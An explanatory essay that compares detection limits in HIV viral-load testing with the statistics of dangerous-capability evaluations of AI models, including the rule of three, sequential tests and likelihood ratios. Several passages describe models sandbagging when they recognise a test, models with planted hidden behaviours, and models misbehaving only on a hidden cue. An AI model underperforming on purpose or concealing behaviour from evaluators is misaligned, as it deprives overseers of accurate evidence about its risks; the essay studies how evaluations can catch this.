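# Undetectable is not absent: detection limits in HIV monitoring and in tests for dangerous AI capabilities

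## What "undetectable" and "no dangerous capability found" report

In HIV care, an undetectable viral load means that the amount of virus in a blood sample was below what the test can measure, commonly 50 copies of the virus's genetic material per milliliter. It does not mean that the virus is gone. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish similar results. Before releasing a model, they test whether it can do things that could cause severe harm, such as attacking a computer network unaided. They often conclude that the model showed no dangerous capability, or too little to cross a threshold they had set in advance.

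In both fields, it is easy to treat a negative test result as proof of absence, and sometimes this does no harm. The question is when a negative result justifies concluding that something is absent, and when it shows only that the test did not find it. HIV is the better place to start because laboratories can prepare samples with a known amount of virus, and doctors have followed patients for years after a negative result. Evaluators of AI models have less of both kinds of evidence.

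### HIV and the viral load test

HIV, the human immunodeficiency virus, infects a class of immune cells called CD4 cells, copies itself inside them and destroys them. Without treatment, the immune system weakens until it can no longer fight infections, according to *HIV and AIDS*, a fact sheet from the World Health Organization (WHO). Antiretroviral therapy (ART) is a combination of drugs that stops the copying. People take it as daily pills or scheduled injections, according to HIVinfo's *HIV and AIDS*, a US government guide. WHO (2026) estimates that 41.0 million people were living with HIV at the end of 2025, 32.1 million of them on ART. Of those on treatment, 95% had a suppressed viral load (uncertainty range 72% to above 98%).

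HIV drugs do not remove cells that already carry the virus. Some of those cells live for years with HIV dormant inside them, and this reservoir can restart the infection when treatment stops. The US government's glossary entry *Undetectable Viral Load* therefore warns that a person with an undetectable viral load is not cured.

Viral load is the concentration of HIV RNA, the molecule that carries the virus's genes, in blood plasma, the fluid left after a centrifuge removes the cells. In *Virologic and Immunologic Monitoring in HIV Care*, the New York State guideline, Peddireddy, Ojeda-Martinez and colleagues (2025) write that viral load should fall at least tenfold in the first four weeks of ART, and that patients without drug resistance usually get below 50 copies/ml within three months. They also note that all current viral load tests measure cell-free virus in plasma. The reservoir is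 in cells, so a plasma test would miss it even if the test could detect a single virus particle.

Laboratories measure viral load with the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. In Roche's cobas HIV-1 test, whose instructions WHO (2023) reprinted in a public report on the product, chemicals break open the virus particles in half a milliliter of plasma. The released RNA sticks to magnetic glass beads while washes remove the rest. An enzyme turns the RNA into DNA and copies two stretches of the HIV genome, roughly doubling their number with each cycle. Short probes in the mixture carry a fluorescent dye next to a second molecule that keeps it dark. When a probe binds to HIV sequence, the enzyme cuts the probe, which frees the dye and makes the mixture glow. The more RNA there was at the start, the fewer cycles it takes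 for the glow to appear. Software converts the cycle count into copies per milliliter by comparing it with the result for a fixed amount of artificial RNA that went through every step alongside the patient's.

At 20 copies/ml, the bottom of the range, half a milliliter of plasma holds ten copies on average. At the same concentration, the roughly three liters of plasma in an adult hold about 60,000.

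### Three results that patients hear as one

At the low end, the cobas test on half a milliliter of plasma gives a result in one of three forms:

- "Target not detected": no HIV signal appeared.
- "Detected, less than 20 copies/ml": a signal appeared, but it was too weak for a trustworthy number.
- A number, such as 35 copies/ml.

Clinics commonly use "undetectable" for all three as long as the number is under 50, a threshold that reflects an older generation of tests, according to *HIV-1 low-level viraemia assessed with 3 commercial real-time PCR assays* (Ruelle, Debaisieux and colleagues, 2012). aidsmap's patient guide, *What does undetectable mean?*, uses the word more broadly, for results reported as "<200", "<50", "target not detected", "zero" or "negative". Grouping these results together is sound as advice, since the patient should keep taking the drugs in every case, but it discards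 information about the blood sample.

A patient with 35 copies/ml can be classed as detectable, suppressed or undetectable, depending on the definition and the type of sample. Edema and Balogun, in *Ending the HIV epidemic*, reviewed the test directories of four large American laboratories and found that all four would report this patient as detectable. The New York guideline by Peddireddy and colleagues sets the threshold at 50, which makes the patient undetectable. WHO's 2023 policy brief *The role of HIV viral suppression in improving individual health* reserves "undetectable" for virus "not detected by test used", so the patient is only suppressed. If the clinic had sent dried plasma on a card instead of a tube of blood, the result would most likely have been "not detected", because the cobas test needs several hundred copies/ml to work reliably from a card. The patient would then be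 undetectable by WHO's definition too.

The physician Paul Sax met the same problem after his hospital bought a better test. In *TaqMan HIV RNA Assay* (2009), a post on a *New England Journal of Medicine* blog, he described long-treated patients whose results now came back at 125, 94 and 49, the last only one copy above the new test's lower limit of 48. Sax suspected that the readings were real but clinically unimportant. He added in the comments that a colleague had stayed with the older, less accurate test because he disliked getting such results.

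The distinction between "detected, less than 20" and "not detected" is also less reliable than it looks. Ruelle and colleagues advised laboratories not to report it to doctors, because repeat tests of the same sample so often disagree about it. *Association of Low Level Viremia with Inflammation and Mortality in HIV-Infected Adults* obtained the raw values under 20 from the manufacturer, but still cautions that a raw value of zero need not mean a true level of zero. Yaman and Alay Kara (2026) give the most careful wording in *Association Between HIV-1 RNA Detection Status and HBV DNA Detection*, where an undetected result means "below the assay's detection capability" and does not establish that the viral material is absent.

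### How a test can miss

Laboratories distinguish two limits, and the word "undetectable" doesn't specify which is meant. The *limit of detection* is the lowest concentration at which a test gives a positive result with a stated probability, usually 95%. The *limit of quantification* is the lowest concentration at which the test gives a number precise enough to use. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool* follows a laboratory standard that adds a *limit of blank*, the highest reading expected from a sample with nothing in it. For the cobas test on half a milliliter of plasma, the detection limit is 13.2 copies/ml and the quantification limit is 20 copies/ml, because it takes less RNA to produce a glow than to produce one that the software can time well.

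However, a test can sometimes detect virus below its detection limit. In Roche's own trials, the test gave a positive result for 125 of 189 samples at 5 copies/ml, well under the limit. The other 64 were *false negatives*, meaning that the samples contained virus but the result was "not detected". A *false positive* is a positive result for a sample without virus, and there were none among 189 samples of virus-free plasma. A positive result below the limit is therefore good evidence of virus, but a negative result doesn't rule out a range of low levels.

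*Sensitivity* is the share of samples containing the target that a test reports as positive, and *specificity* is the share of samples without it that the test reports as negative. Both depend on what counts as the target. The laboratories that evaluated the cobas test for WHO found a sensitivity of 98.0% and a specificity of 94.9% in plasma, but their target was treatment failure, with a threshold of 1,000 copies/ml. Those figures measure how well the test separates patients above and below that threshold, not how well it detects the virus at 5 copies/ml, where it missed a third of the samples.

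A *positive control* is a sample known to contain the target. Each cobas batch includes one with a little HIV, one with a lot, and a negative control with none. If any of the three comes out wrong, the software voids the results. This rules out dead reagents and a broken machine as explanations for "not detected", but not a virus that the test's chemistry fits badly. Roche warns in its instructions that rare mutations in the stretches of HIV the test copies can make it undercount the virus or miss it. Peddireddy and colleagues mention that viral load tests may not accurately quantify a group of strains called group O. For a patient with such a virus, the result can be wrong even when every control passes and the patient has a lot of virus.

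### Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual subjects: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research without human help. Developers run these tests on their own models, usually in consultation with relevant specialists. Government institutes and private evaluators also run some. The tests range from question sets that software can administer and grade, which are the cheapest, to studies in which novices attempt a task with and without the model's help, which are the most expensive.

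A model's score depends heavily on *elicitation*, the work testers put into drawing out a skill: the prompts, tools, any extra training, and computing budget. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type in a published benchmark. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better working procedure, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts, so the 5% reflected the first testers' setup.

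Developers use these results to make release decisions under safety frameworks, which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and several others have published. A framework names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerable without safeguards, such as giving people with basic technical training significant help in building and using a biological weapon. If the evaluation shows that a model has reached such a threshold, the developer must add safeguards or reassess the remaining risk with safeguards in place. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer can release it without those safeguards. A false negative therefore puts a dangerous model into use without the protections the developer's own rules require.

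Frontier Model Forum describes three common ways of setting the threshold for a dangerous capability, and a negative result depends on something different in each. A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe, so a mistake about the older model carries over to the new one. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts believe novices lack and would need to cause the harm, such as competence in a wet lab. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that the experts are right about the bottleneck. Threat simulation avoids that assumption by having people work through a large part of an attack scenario, but it needs enough participants to detect any difference.

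HIV clinics also assume that a good result can go out of date. Peddireddy and colleagues recommend a new viral load test at least every four months, or every six or twelve months for stable patients. A released AI model's test result also goes out of date, even if the model itself doesn't change, because people keep finding better tools and prompts for it.

### "Never" and "not enough"

Evaluations of AI models produce two kinds of null result that are easy to confuse: the model never succeeded in any attempt, or its score stayed below a preset threshold. Suppose a developer sets 20 hacking tasks and will add safeguards if a model solves ten. A model that solves seven and a model that solves none are both reported as "below threshold". The first model can hack, so the developer can claim only that it can't hack well enough to matter, and that claim depends on the choice of tasks and threshold.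 The second may be unable to hack, or it may succeed one time in a hundred, and 20 attempts would usually not reveal which. Any claim that it can't hack depends on how many attempts the testers made and how much effort went into each. Seven successes resemble an HIV reading of 35 copies/ml, and none resembles "target not detected".

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can set only a lower bound on what a model can do, by proving that it has a capability when it succeeds at a task. A model's failure proves little, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether the elicitation was good enough. They think more thorough testing of the current kind cannot fix this.

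Logically, this holds for HIV tests too, since no assay has ever shown that a patient's plasma contains zero copies of the virus. In practice, though, a viral load test does give an upper bound. At 20 copies/ml the cobas test missed 3 of 189 samples, so a result of "not detected" makes a level that high unlikely. The laboratory knows the miss rate because it put the virus into those samples itself. Barnett and Thiergart's argument therefore seems strongest where evaluators have no model that they already know has the skill, because they then cannot measure how often their test misses it. Barnett and Thiergart also allow an exception in principle when the worry is misuse by people. Evaluators then need only be better than attackers at drawing out the capability, which is possible if evaluators can retrain the model and attackers cannot steal it. Barnett and Thiergart thought that the evaluations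 of 2024 fell short even of this.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when someone draws it out, while a tendency, or propensity, is what it does of its own accord in a given situation. A model may be able to write a working attack program but refuse every time someone asks for one. If testers score those refusals as failures, the model gets a low mark for a skill it has. Frontier Model Forum lists checking for this among good practices. Testers can also make the reverse mistake, which is to see a model behave well in a thousand trials and conclude that it could not have behaved otherwise.

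Similarly, in a patient on ART, the plasma viral load shows how much virus is circulating under treatment, but not what the reservoir would do without the drugs. The direct way to find out is to stop the drugs under supervision. Training a model to refuse may likewise suppress the behavior while leaving the ability unchanged.

Drawing blood does not lower the concentration of virus, but a model might recognize a test for hacking skill and do badly on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart discuss this possibility, usually called "sandbagging". They add that "honeypots", situations in which a model could do harm and apparently get away with it, can expose bad behavior but cannot certify good behavior, since the model may recognize those as well. Repeating a test does not help if every attempt errs in the same direction. The closest equivalent in HIV testing is a strain that the test's chemistry does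 not match, where the controls pass and a repeat test can give the same wrong result.

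## What a negative result can rule out: the statistics

The lowest level a negative result can rule out depends on how much material the testers examined and how often the test detects what is there. The same calculation applies to a tube of plasma and a set of prompts.

### Virus in a tube

Suppose that plasma contains c copies of HIV RNA per milliliter and that the laboratory tests v milliliters of it. The sample then contains c·v copies on average, but the actual number varies because the copies are randomly distributed in the plasma. The test also misses some of the copies in the sample, so let e be the probability that it detects any given copy.

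To get the chance of a negative result, imagine the plasma as N droplets, each too small to hold more than one copy. A given droplet holds a copy with probability c·v/N and produces a signal with probability e·c·v/N. The result is negative only if every droplet stays silent, which has probability

(1 − e·c·v/N)^N

As the droplets shrink and N grows, this approaches

P(negative) = exp(−e·c·v)

where exp(−x) means 2.718 raised to the power −x. This is the Poisson formula for zero events. Only the product e·c·v matters, which is the number of copies the test should detect on average. If that number is 1, the test comes back negative 37% of the time. At 2 it does so 14% of the time, and at 3 only 5%.

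The 95% limit of detection is therefore the concentration at which the test should detect three copies on average, or c ≈ 3/(e·v). (The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20.) *A novel droplet digital PCR human mtDNA assay for fecal source tracking* uses the same step to set the detection limit for a quite different target.

*Replicate Aptima Assay for Quantifying Residual Plasma Viremia* (Bakkour, Deng and colleagues, 2020) estimated e for a commercial viral load test that uses half a milliliter of plasma. Each copy had a 62.5% chance of producing a positive result. At 3 copies/ml, half a milliliter holds 1.5 copies on average. The test should detect an average of 0.94 copies, so it misses the virus 39% of the time. To reduce the chance of a miss, the team ran the same test on nine half-milliliter portions of one sample. Together the portions hold 13.5 copies on average, and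 the tests should detect 8.4 of them. The chance that all nine tests come back negative is about one in 4,600. By the formula, the 95% limit drops from 9.6 copies/ml for one test to 1.1 for nine.

Nine negative tests do not rule out lower levels. Bakkour and colleagues calculate that at 0.5 copies/ml, all nine tests would be negative 25% of the time, and 18 tests would all be negative 6% of the time. A value of e estimated from one set of samples also may not hold for another. In *Automated Multireplicate Quantification of Persistent HIV-1 Viremia in Individuals on Antiretroviral Therapy*, Jacobs, Tosiano and colleagues (2020) measured a limit of 3.0 copies/ml for the same nine-test method, which implies an e nearer 0.2.

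The formula also fits Roche's cobas test. Its limit of 13.2 copies/ml implies an e of about 0.45, which predicts that 32% of samples at 5 copies/ml will test negative. In Roche's trials, 34% did. The limit probably comes from the same kind of dilutions, so the match shows little more than that the curve has the right shape.

### Zero events in n trials

Now replace the droplets with prompts. An evaluator gives a model n prompts, and each has the same chance p of drawing a harmful answer, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no harmful answer at all is

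P(no event) = (1 − p)^n

which is the droplet expression again, with p for the chance that one droplet gives a signal. When p is small, it is almost equal to exp(−n·p). A clean result therefore has a 5% chance when n·p is about 3, and the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. Its standard reference is a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, though *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it back to 1975. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact version, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which matters mainly when n is small.

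| | Blood test | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Amount examined | v milliliters | n prompts |
| Detections expected | e·c·v | n·p |
| Chance of finding nothing | exp(−e·c·v) | (1 − p)^n, close to exp(−n·p) |
| Level missed 5% of the time | c ≈ 3/(e·v) | p ≈ 3/n |

The AI column has no e because the chance p already includes how well the prompts draw out the behavior and how reliably the grader recognizes it. The evaluator sees only the combined result. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection was, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients, but not for how thorough the detection was.

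Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a public benchmark of 520 harmful requests. Zero harmful answers in 520 would put the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers at 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000, well below that bound, would complete the benchmark without a harmful answer 59% of the time. That rate may still be far too high for a product with many users, since a million such requests would draw about a thousand harmful answers.

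Kaur's table below shows how quickly a benchmark of a given size stops being useful as the harm gets rarer. Each cell is the chance of a completely clean result.

| True rate of harmful answers | 250 prompts | 520 | 2,100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
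| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

### Clearing a model against a threshold

To base a decision on an upper bound, someone has to name the rate that would be too high. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi set this up as a one-sided test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. The evaluator runs n independent trials, counts k successes, and tests whether the model's true success rate is below a threshold p0. The evaluator starts by assuming that the rate is at least p0, and rejects that assumption only if k or fewer successes would be improbable at a rate of p0. A small evaluation therefore fails to clear the model, whereas common practice would clear the model by default.

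At the usual 5% error rate, 299 trials with no success are enough to rule out a success rate of 1% or more. So are 473 trials with one success, or 628 with two. By the same arithmetic, if a model fails all of 20 hacking tasks, we can conclude only that its success rate on such tasks is probably below 14%.

Hundreds of trials are quick to run when each is one question, but slow when each is a day of simulated hacking. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi therefore also derive a sequential test, which lets the evaluator stop early. It uses a second, lower rate p1 that would count as absence. After each trial, the evaluator computes how many times more probable the results so far are at p1 than at p0, and stops when that ratio is high enough to conclude that the capability is absent or low enough to give up on showing that. If p0 is 1% and p1 is 0.1%, each failure multiplies the ratio by 1.009 and each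 success divides it by ten, so one success cancels about 254 failures. With 5% error rates, a model that never succeeds would pass after 326 trials. A fixed-length test would need 628 trials to give a model at the lower rate a 95% chance of passing. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that the sequential test saves up to 40% of the trials on average when the capability is truly absent.

The saving depends on p1, and the statistics don't determine its value. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on driver-assistance systems, criticizes one published method of choosing p1 as arbitrary and as having a large effect on the amount of testing required.

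Developers usually test for many capabilities at once, which raises the chance of at least one error. If a model were right at the threshold on 20 separate capabilities, and each test had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, at least one test would do so 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, one of two that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt to this problem, divides the permitted error rate by the number of capabilities. With 20 capabilities and a 1% threshold, the number of clean trials needed for each capability rises from 299 to 597. They applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability had too few trials for the thresholds in their own policy claims.

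Relative assessments, which compare a new model with an older one, need even more data. If the older model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the new one half as often, Kaur's simulations show that a test with 520 prompts per model would detect the improvement only 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

### How far a clean result should move the odds

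Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much a clean result should change anyone's mind, which a bound does not measure. The ratio is the probability of the result if the risk is elevated, divided by its probability if the risk is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result carries no information. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the result favors "acceptable". Multiplying the evaluator's prior odds that the risk is elevated by this ratio gives the odds after the result.

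Kaur treats one harm rate as elevated and half that rate as acceptable, because safety reports often claim reductions of 50%. Suppose the elevated rate is one in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is one in 2,000. The probability of a clean run of 520 prompts is 59% at the elevated rate and 77% at the acceptable rate, a ratio of 0.77. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now give the elevated rate a probability of 44%. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls from 50% to 7%.

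The number of prompts needed to reach a given ratio τ is approximately

n ≈ −ln τ / (p·(1 − r))

where p is the elevated rate and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of it, here one half. At p = 1%, halving the odds takes 138 prompts and cutting them tenfold takes 458. AdvBench is big enough for either. At one in 10,000, the tenfold cut would take 46,049 prompts.

Kaur then assumes a largest feasible number of prompts, N, and derives two theorems from the same expression. If the rate is above a minimum of −ln τ / (N·(1 − r)), some feasible benchmark can provide the required evidence, and its size can be calculated in advance. If the rate is below that minimum, no feasible benchmark can, however varied its prompts. When N is 100,000 and the evidence only has to halve the odds, the minimum is about one in 72,000. Kaur argues that if the risk of help with weapons of mass destruction falls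 below the minimum, developers should stop building larger benchmarks for it and rely on other evidence. Kaur does not claim that it does, since nobody has good estimates of those rates.

"Impossible" here means impossible with a given number of prompts. A developer who could run ten million automated prompts would move the boundary to about one in 7 million. The number of prompts needed also depends on what rate counts as acceptable. If the alternative to an elevated rate is that the model never does the thing, r is zero and half as many prompts are enough. A stricter grader that also flags borderline answers can move a category across the boundary, because it makes the counted event more common and common events are easier to rule out. Recounting or reformatting the same graded results adds no information.

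### When a clean result outweighs a failure

Kaur shows that many harmless answers can together provide more evidence about a rate than one harmful answer. With 520 prompts, finding no harmful answers is stronger evidence than finding a single one whenever the elevated rate is above one in 750. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts.

If an elevated rate is one harmful answer in 500 and an acceptable rate is one in 1,000, a run of 520 answers with none harmful shifts the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of 1.68. A run with exactly one harmful answer shifts them toward "elevated" by a factor of only 1.19, because even an acceptable model would produce one fairly often.

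Kaur's headline example is weaker than it sounds. Kaur writes that at an elevated rate of 1%, the clean sheet carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm. But at that rate, as Kaur acknowledges elsewhere in the paper, a single harm also favors the acceptable hypothesis, because an elevated model should have produced about five harmful answers in 520 and an acceptable one about 2.6. A clean sheet outweighs a single harm that favors the elevated hypothesis only in a narrow range of elevated rates, from about one in 750 to one in 375.

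None of this applies to the question of whether a model can do something at all. A company deciding whether a model can write a working attack program is usually asking that question. Kaur agrees that, for this question, one reproducible success is strong evidence, limited only by the chance of a false positive, while failing to find a rare success is almost no evidence of inability.

### Capable and incapable models

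So far p has stood for a property of the model. Kaur points out that it also depends on the prompts, the tools and the grader, and restates the analysis with two other rates. One, q1, is the chance that the test procedure produces the harmful result when the model really is dangerous. The other, q0, is the chance that it does so when the model is acceptable. After n independent runs with nothing found, the likelihood ratio is

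[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

In medical terms, q1 is the test's sensitivity and q0 is one minus its specificity. If a blood test detects the virus in two thirds of samples from infected people and never gives a false positive, the ratio for a single negative result is one third.

Skilled testing can therefore provide strong evidence. If a team of experts would succeed with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to achieve the same reduction at an elevated rate of one in 1,000. But if the team would also succeed with 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns cut the odds by a factor of less than eight. If it would succeed with 90% of both kinds, a failed campaign provides no evidence either way. This is why Kaur objects to reporting only how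 often an attack succeeds. These rates are invented for illustration, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

Real procedures can differ just as much. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested a method for detecting models that sandbag, set to flag 10% of genuine models. It flagged 10 of 11 runs of "targeted" sandbagging but only 2 of 11 runs of "uniform" sandbagging. By Kaur's formula, a negative result is good evidence against targeted sandbagging, cutting its odds about tenfold, but it cuts the odds of uniform sandbagging by a factor of only 1.1.

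The only direct way to learn q1 is to run the procedure on a positive control, here a model already known to have the capability. Kaur writes that developers often build such models but almost never report their tests' success rate on them. For a related purpose, *AuditBench* (2026) provides a set of models, each with a specific hidden behavior planted in it, and tests which auditing techniques help uncover that behavior.

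The controls need checking as well. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models against a standard fixed in advance, which required each model to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. Only seven passed. If an audit finds nothing in one of the other six, the control may be at fault, which would make q1 look lower than it is. q1 can also look too high, because a model that recognizes the test and holds back is harder to catch than a cooperative control. A clean result would then seem to be stronger evidence than it is.

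q0 is harder to measure, because it takes a model that somebody already knows to be acceptable. Kaur's advice where no good estimate exists is to use the highest plausible value, which understates the evidence.

### Prompts that resemble one another

All of these formulas need independent trials. Benchmark writers often start from a modest number of templates and paraphrase them, and a model that refuses one version will tend to refuse the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by

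1 + (m − 1)·ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how alike the answers within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With families of 25 and a ρ of just 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be worth about 153, and the upper bound after a clean run would rise from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur warns that putting this *effective sample size* into the earlier formulas is only a rough guide and prefers a model that represents the clustering directly, but the direction is certain: similar prompts make a clean result more likely at any given rate of harm.

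Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports failures by prompt but not by answer. Testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and found that the model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal on four prompts. They did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were worse, which is the number that matters for use because users receive individual answers.

Likewise, a human expert who tries a hundred approaches, each shaped by the last reply, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting again with another tester, or at least with no memory of the first attempt. Kaur thinks that if developers misuse the method in their own favor, they will most likely do it by counting each message as a trial.

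### What the evaluators believed beforehand

A 95% bound of 0.57% means that if the true rate were any higher, a test with no positive results would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a statement of what rates seemed plausible before the test.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much prior expectations can change the upper bound, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. Doctors try a new agent on 167 patients and see no reaction. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead suppose that, before the trial, the doctors expected about the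 same risk as with the old agent and were 95% sure that it was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their 95% upper bound is 0.11%.

A supposedly neutral prior doesn't avoid the issue, because statisticians have several, and after ten clean trials they give 95% limits ranging from nearly zero to 24%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should state what they actually believe. Their own result depends on a prior that places most of its weight very close to zero, which is reasonable for a drug that resembles a safe one. That prior would be harder to defend for a new AI model, because developers usually build each model to be more capable than the last.

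They also show that the highest plausible figure is not always the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three to set the test's false-positive rate at its highest plausible value gave her a less than 2% chance of being ill. Using the best estimate of that rate gave about 5%. She was ill, and the supposedly conservative calculation had made that look less likely. An evaluator faces a similar choice between rates when an automated grader with no recorded errors flags a problem for the first time.

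The release decision also depends on how likely the regulator thought danger was before testing. Kaur calculates that if releasing an unsafe model is 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, a regulator who starts from even odds needs a clean result to cut the odds of danger a hundredfold. That takes 915 prompts if the elevated rate is 1% and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000. A regulator who starts from one-to-ten odds of danger needs only half as many. Two careful people can therefore see the same clean result and disagree about releasing the model without either making a mistake.

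### An upper bound or only a lower one

Kaur presents the analysis partly as a reply to people who dismiss safety benchmarks as close to worthless. Barnett and Thiergart make the weaker claim that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by contrast, defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that sets an upper bound on how much harm, by some measure, a model could do in use. The evaluator picks an easier or similar task, tries to get the model's best performance on it, and extrapolates to the real situation.

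The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can know q1. Kaur's bound applies to what a particular procedure would elicit from the model if the evaluator kept using it. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with what a better procedure might elicit later, which the rule of three does not bound. In their GPT-4 Turbo example, better tools raised the success rate about fourteenfold. If a behavior never appeared on a benchmark, bounding its rate at 0.57%, and a new method then made it fourteen times as common, the rate could be as high as 8% and the original calculation would still be correct.

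Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show how close the two positions are mathematically. They order tests by the severity of the danger each can detect and treat the worst danger found as a lower bound on what the model can do. The chance that the tests miss everything between that level and the model's true level is exp(−S), where S is the combined sensitivity of the tests in between. This is the same as the blood formula, so when S is 3 the chance of a miss is about 5%. Anyone who knew S could turn the lower bound into an upper bound, but Bova and colleagues concede that S will usually be difficult to measure accurately.

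Developers can make up for an unknown q1 with a wide safety margin. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) rate the argument that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe as potentially strong if the developer shows a large margin to allow for later improvements in tools. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly holds that failed tests are good evidence when a system has low capability, but that confidence should fall as results approach the danger threshold. Under either view, a model that fails even the easy parts of a task is a better candidate for clearance than one that narrowly fails the whole task.

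### Where the trials come from

The bound also assumes that the trials come from the conditions people care about, and no number of trials can test that assumption. For the blood formula, the tested plasma must be like the rest of the plasma. That is a fair assumption for virus floating in the blood, but not for the reservoir.

Evaluators of AI models need test prompts that resemble the prompts in use, or some other reason to think that results carry over. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a common measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts averaged about 0.18 against one another and 0.06 against the real queries. But the queries came from ordinary use and the benchmarks imitate attackers, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks quite well. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against, and would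 rather see researchers build one than enlarge the benchmarks.

Without such a link, a clean result sets no limit on harm in use. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain cue, and no test prompt contains it, then p is zero throughout the test and the chance of a clean result is 100% for any n.

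## Laboratory tests of HIV assays on samples of known concentration

One quantity in the blood formula, the chance e that a test detects any given copy of the virus, cannot be derived from theory. Laboratories estimate both e and the detection limit by testing plasma to which they have added a known amount of HIV.

Laboratories start with a concentrated stock of virus, dilute it in steps with plasma from people without HIV, and test each dilution many times. *Analytical Performances of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Type 1 RNA-Based Amplix® Real-Time PCR* reports results for a WHO reference virus diluted to seven levels from 100 down to 10 copies/ml, with 37 to 65 tests at each level. Software can then fit an S-shaped curve to the share of positive results at each level to estimate the 95% detection limit.

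Jacobs and colleagues ran their nine-portion test on 25 samples at each of six concentrations. It detected virus in all 25 samples at 20 and at 5 copies/ml, 22 at 2.5, 18 at 1.25, 13 at 0.625 and none at zero. A curve fitted to these results gave their detection limit of 3.0 copies/ml, but with only 25 samples per concentration, the true limit could plausibly be from 2.1 to 3.8.

The "known" concentration is itself a measurement. Ruelle and colleagues used a stock that three Brussels laboratories had been running as a routine control, each on a different manufacturer's test. The average result was about 1,350 copies/ml on the Siemens test, 1,510 on Abbott's and 2,340 on Roche's. They took an average, about 1,700, as the true value. If they had used Roche's result alone, the stated concentration of every dilution and every detection limit they calculated would have been 38% higher.

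### From 500 copies to 20

In the late 1990s, routine tests could not measure HIV below 400 or 500 copies/ml. *Prevalence and Impact of Minority Variant Drug Resistance Mutations* used samples from 1996 to 2002 that laboratories had measured with branched-DNA tests, which attach many labels to the viral RNA instead of copying it. The lower limit of these tests was 500 copies/ml for some and 50 for others. Roche's Amplicor test, an early PCR test, measured from 400 to 750,000 copies/ml with standard plasma preparation, according to the label published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A second, "UltraSensitive" preparation lowered the test's limit to 50 copies/ml.

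Real-time PCR, which tracks the glow during copying, lowered the limit again. *HIV‐1 DNA decay is faster in children who initiate ART* lists the tests that one long-running study used in turn, with their limits in copies per milliliter: Amplicor (400), Amplicor (50), Abbott's real-time test (40) and Roche's (20). The limits for the Abbott and Roche tests apply to a full milliliter of plasma. With a fifth of a milliliter, which is often all a small child can spare, they were 150 and 100. Using a fifth of the plasma raised the limit about four- or fivefold, close to what the formula predicts.

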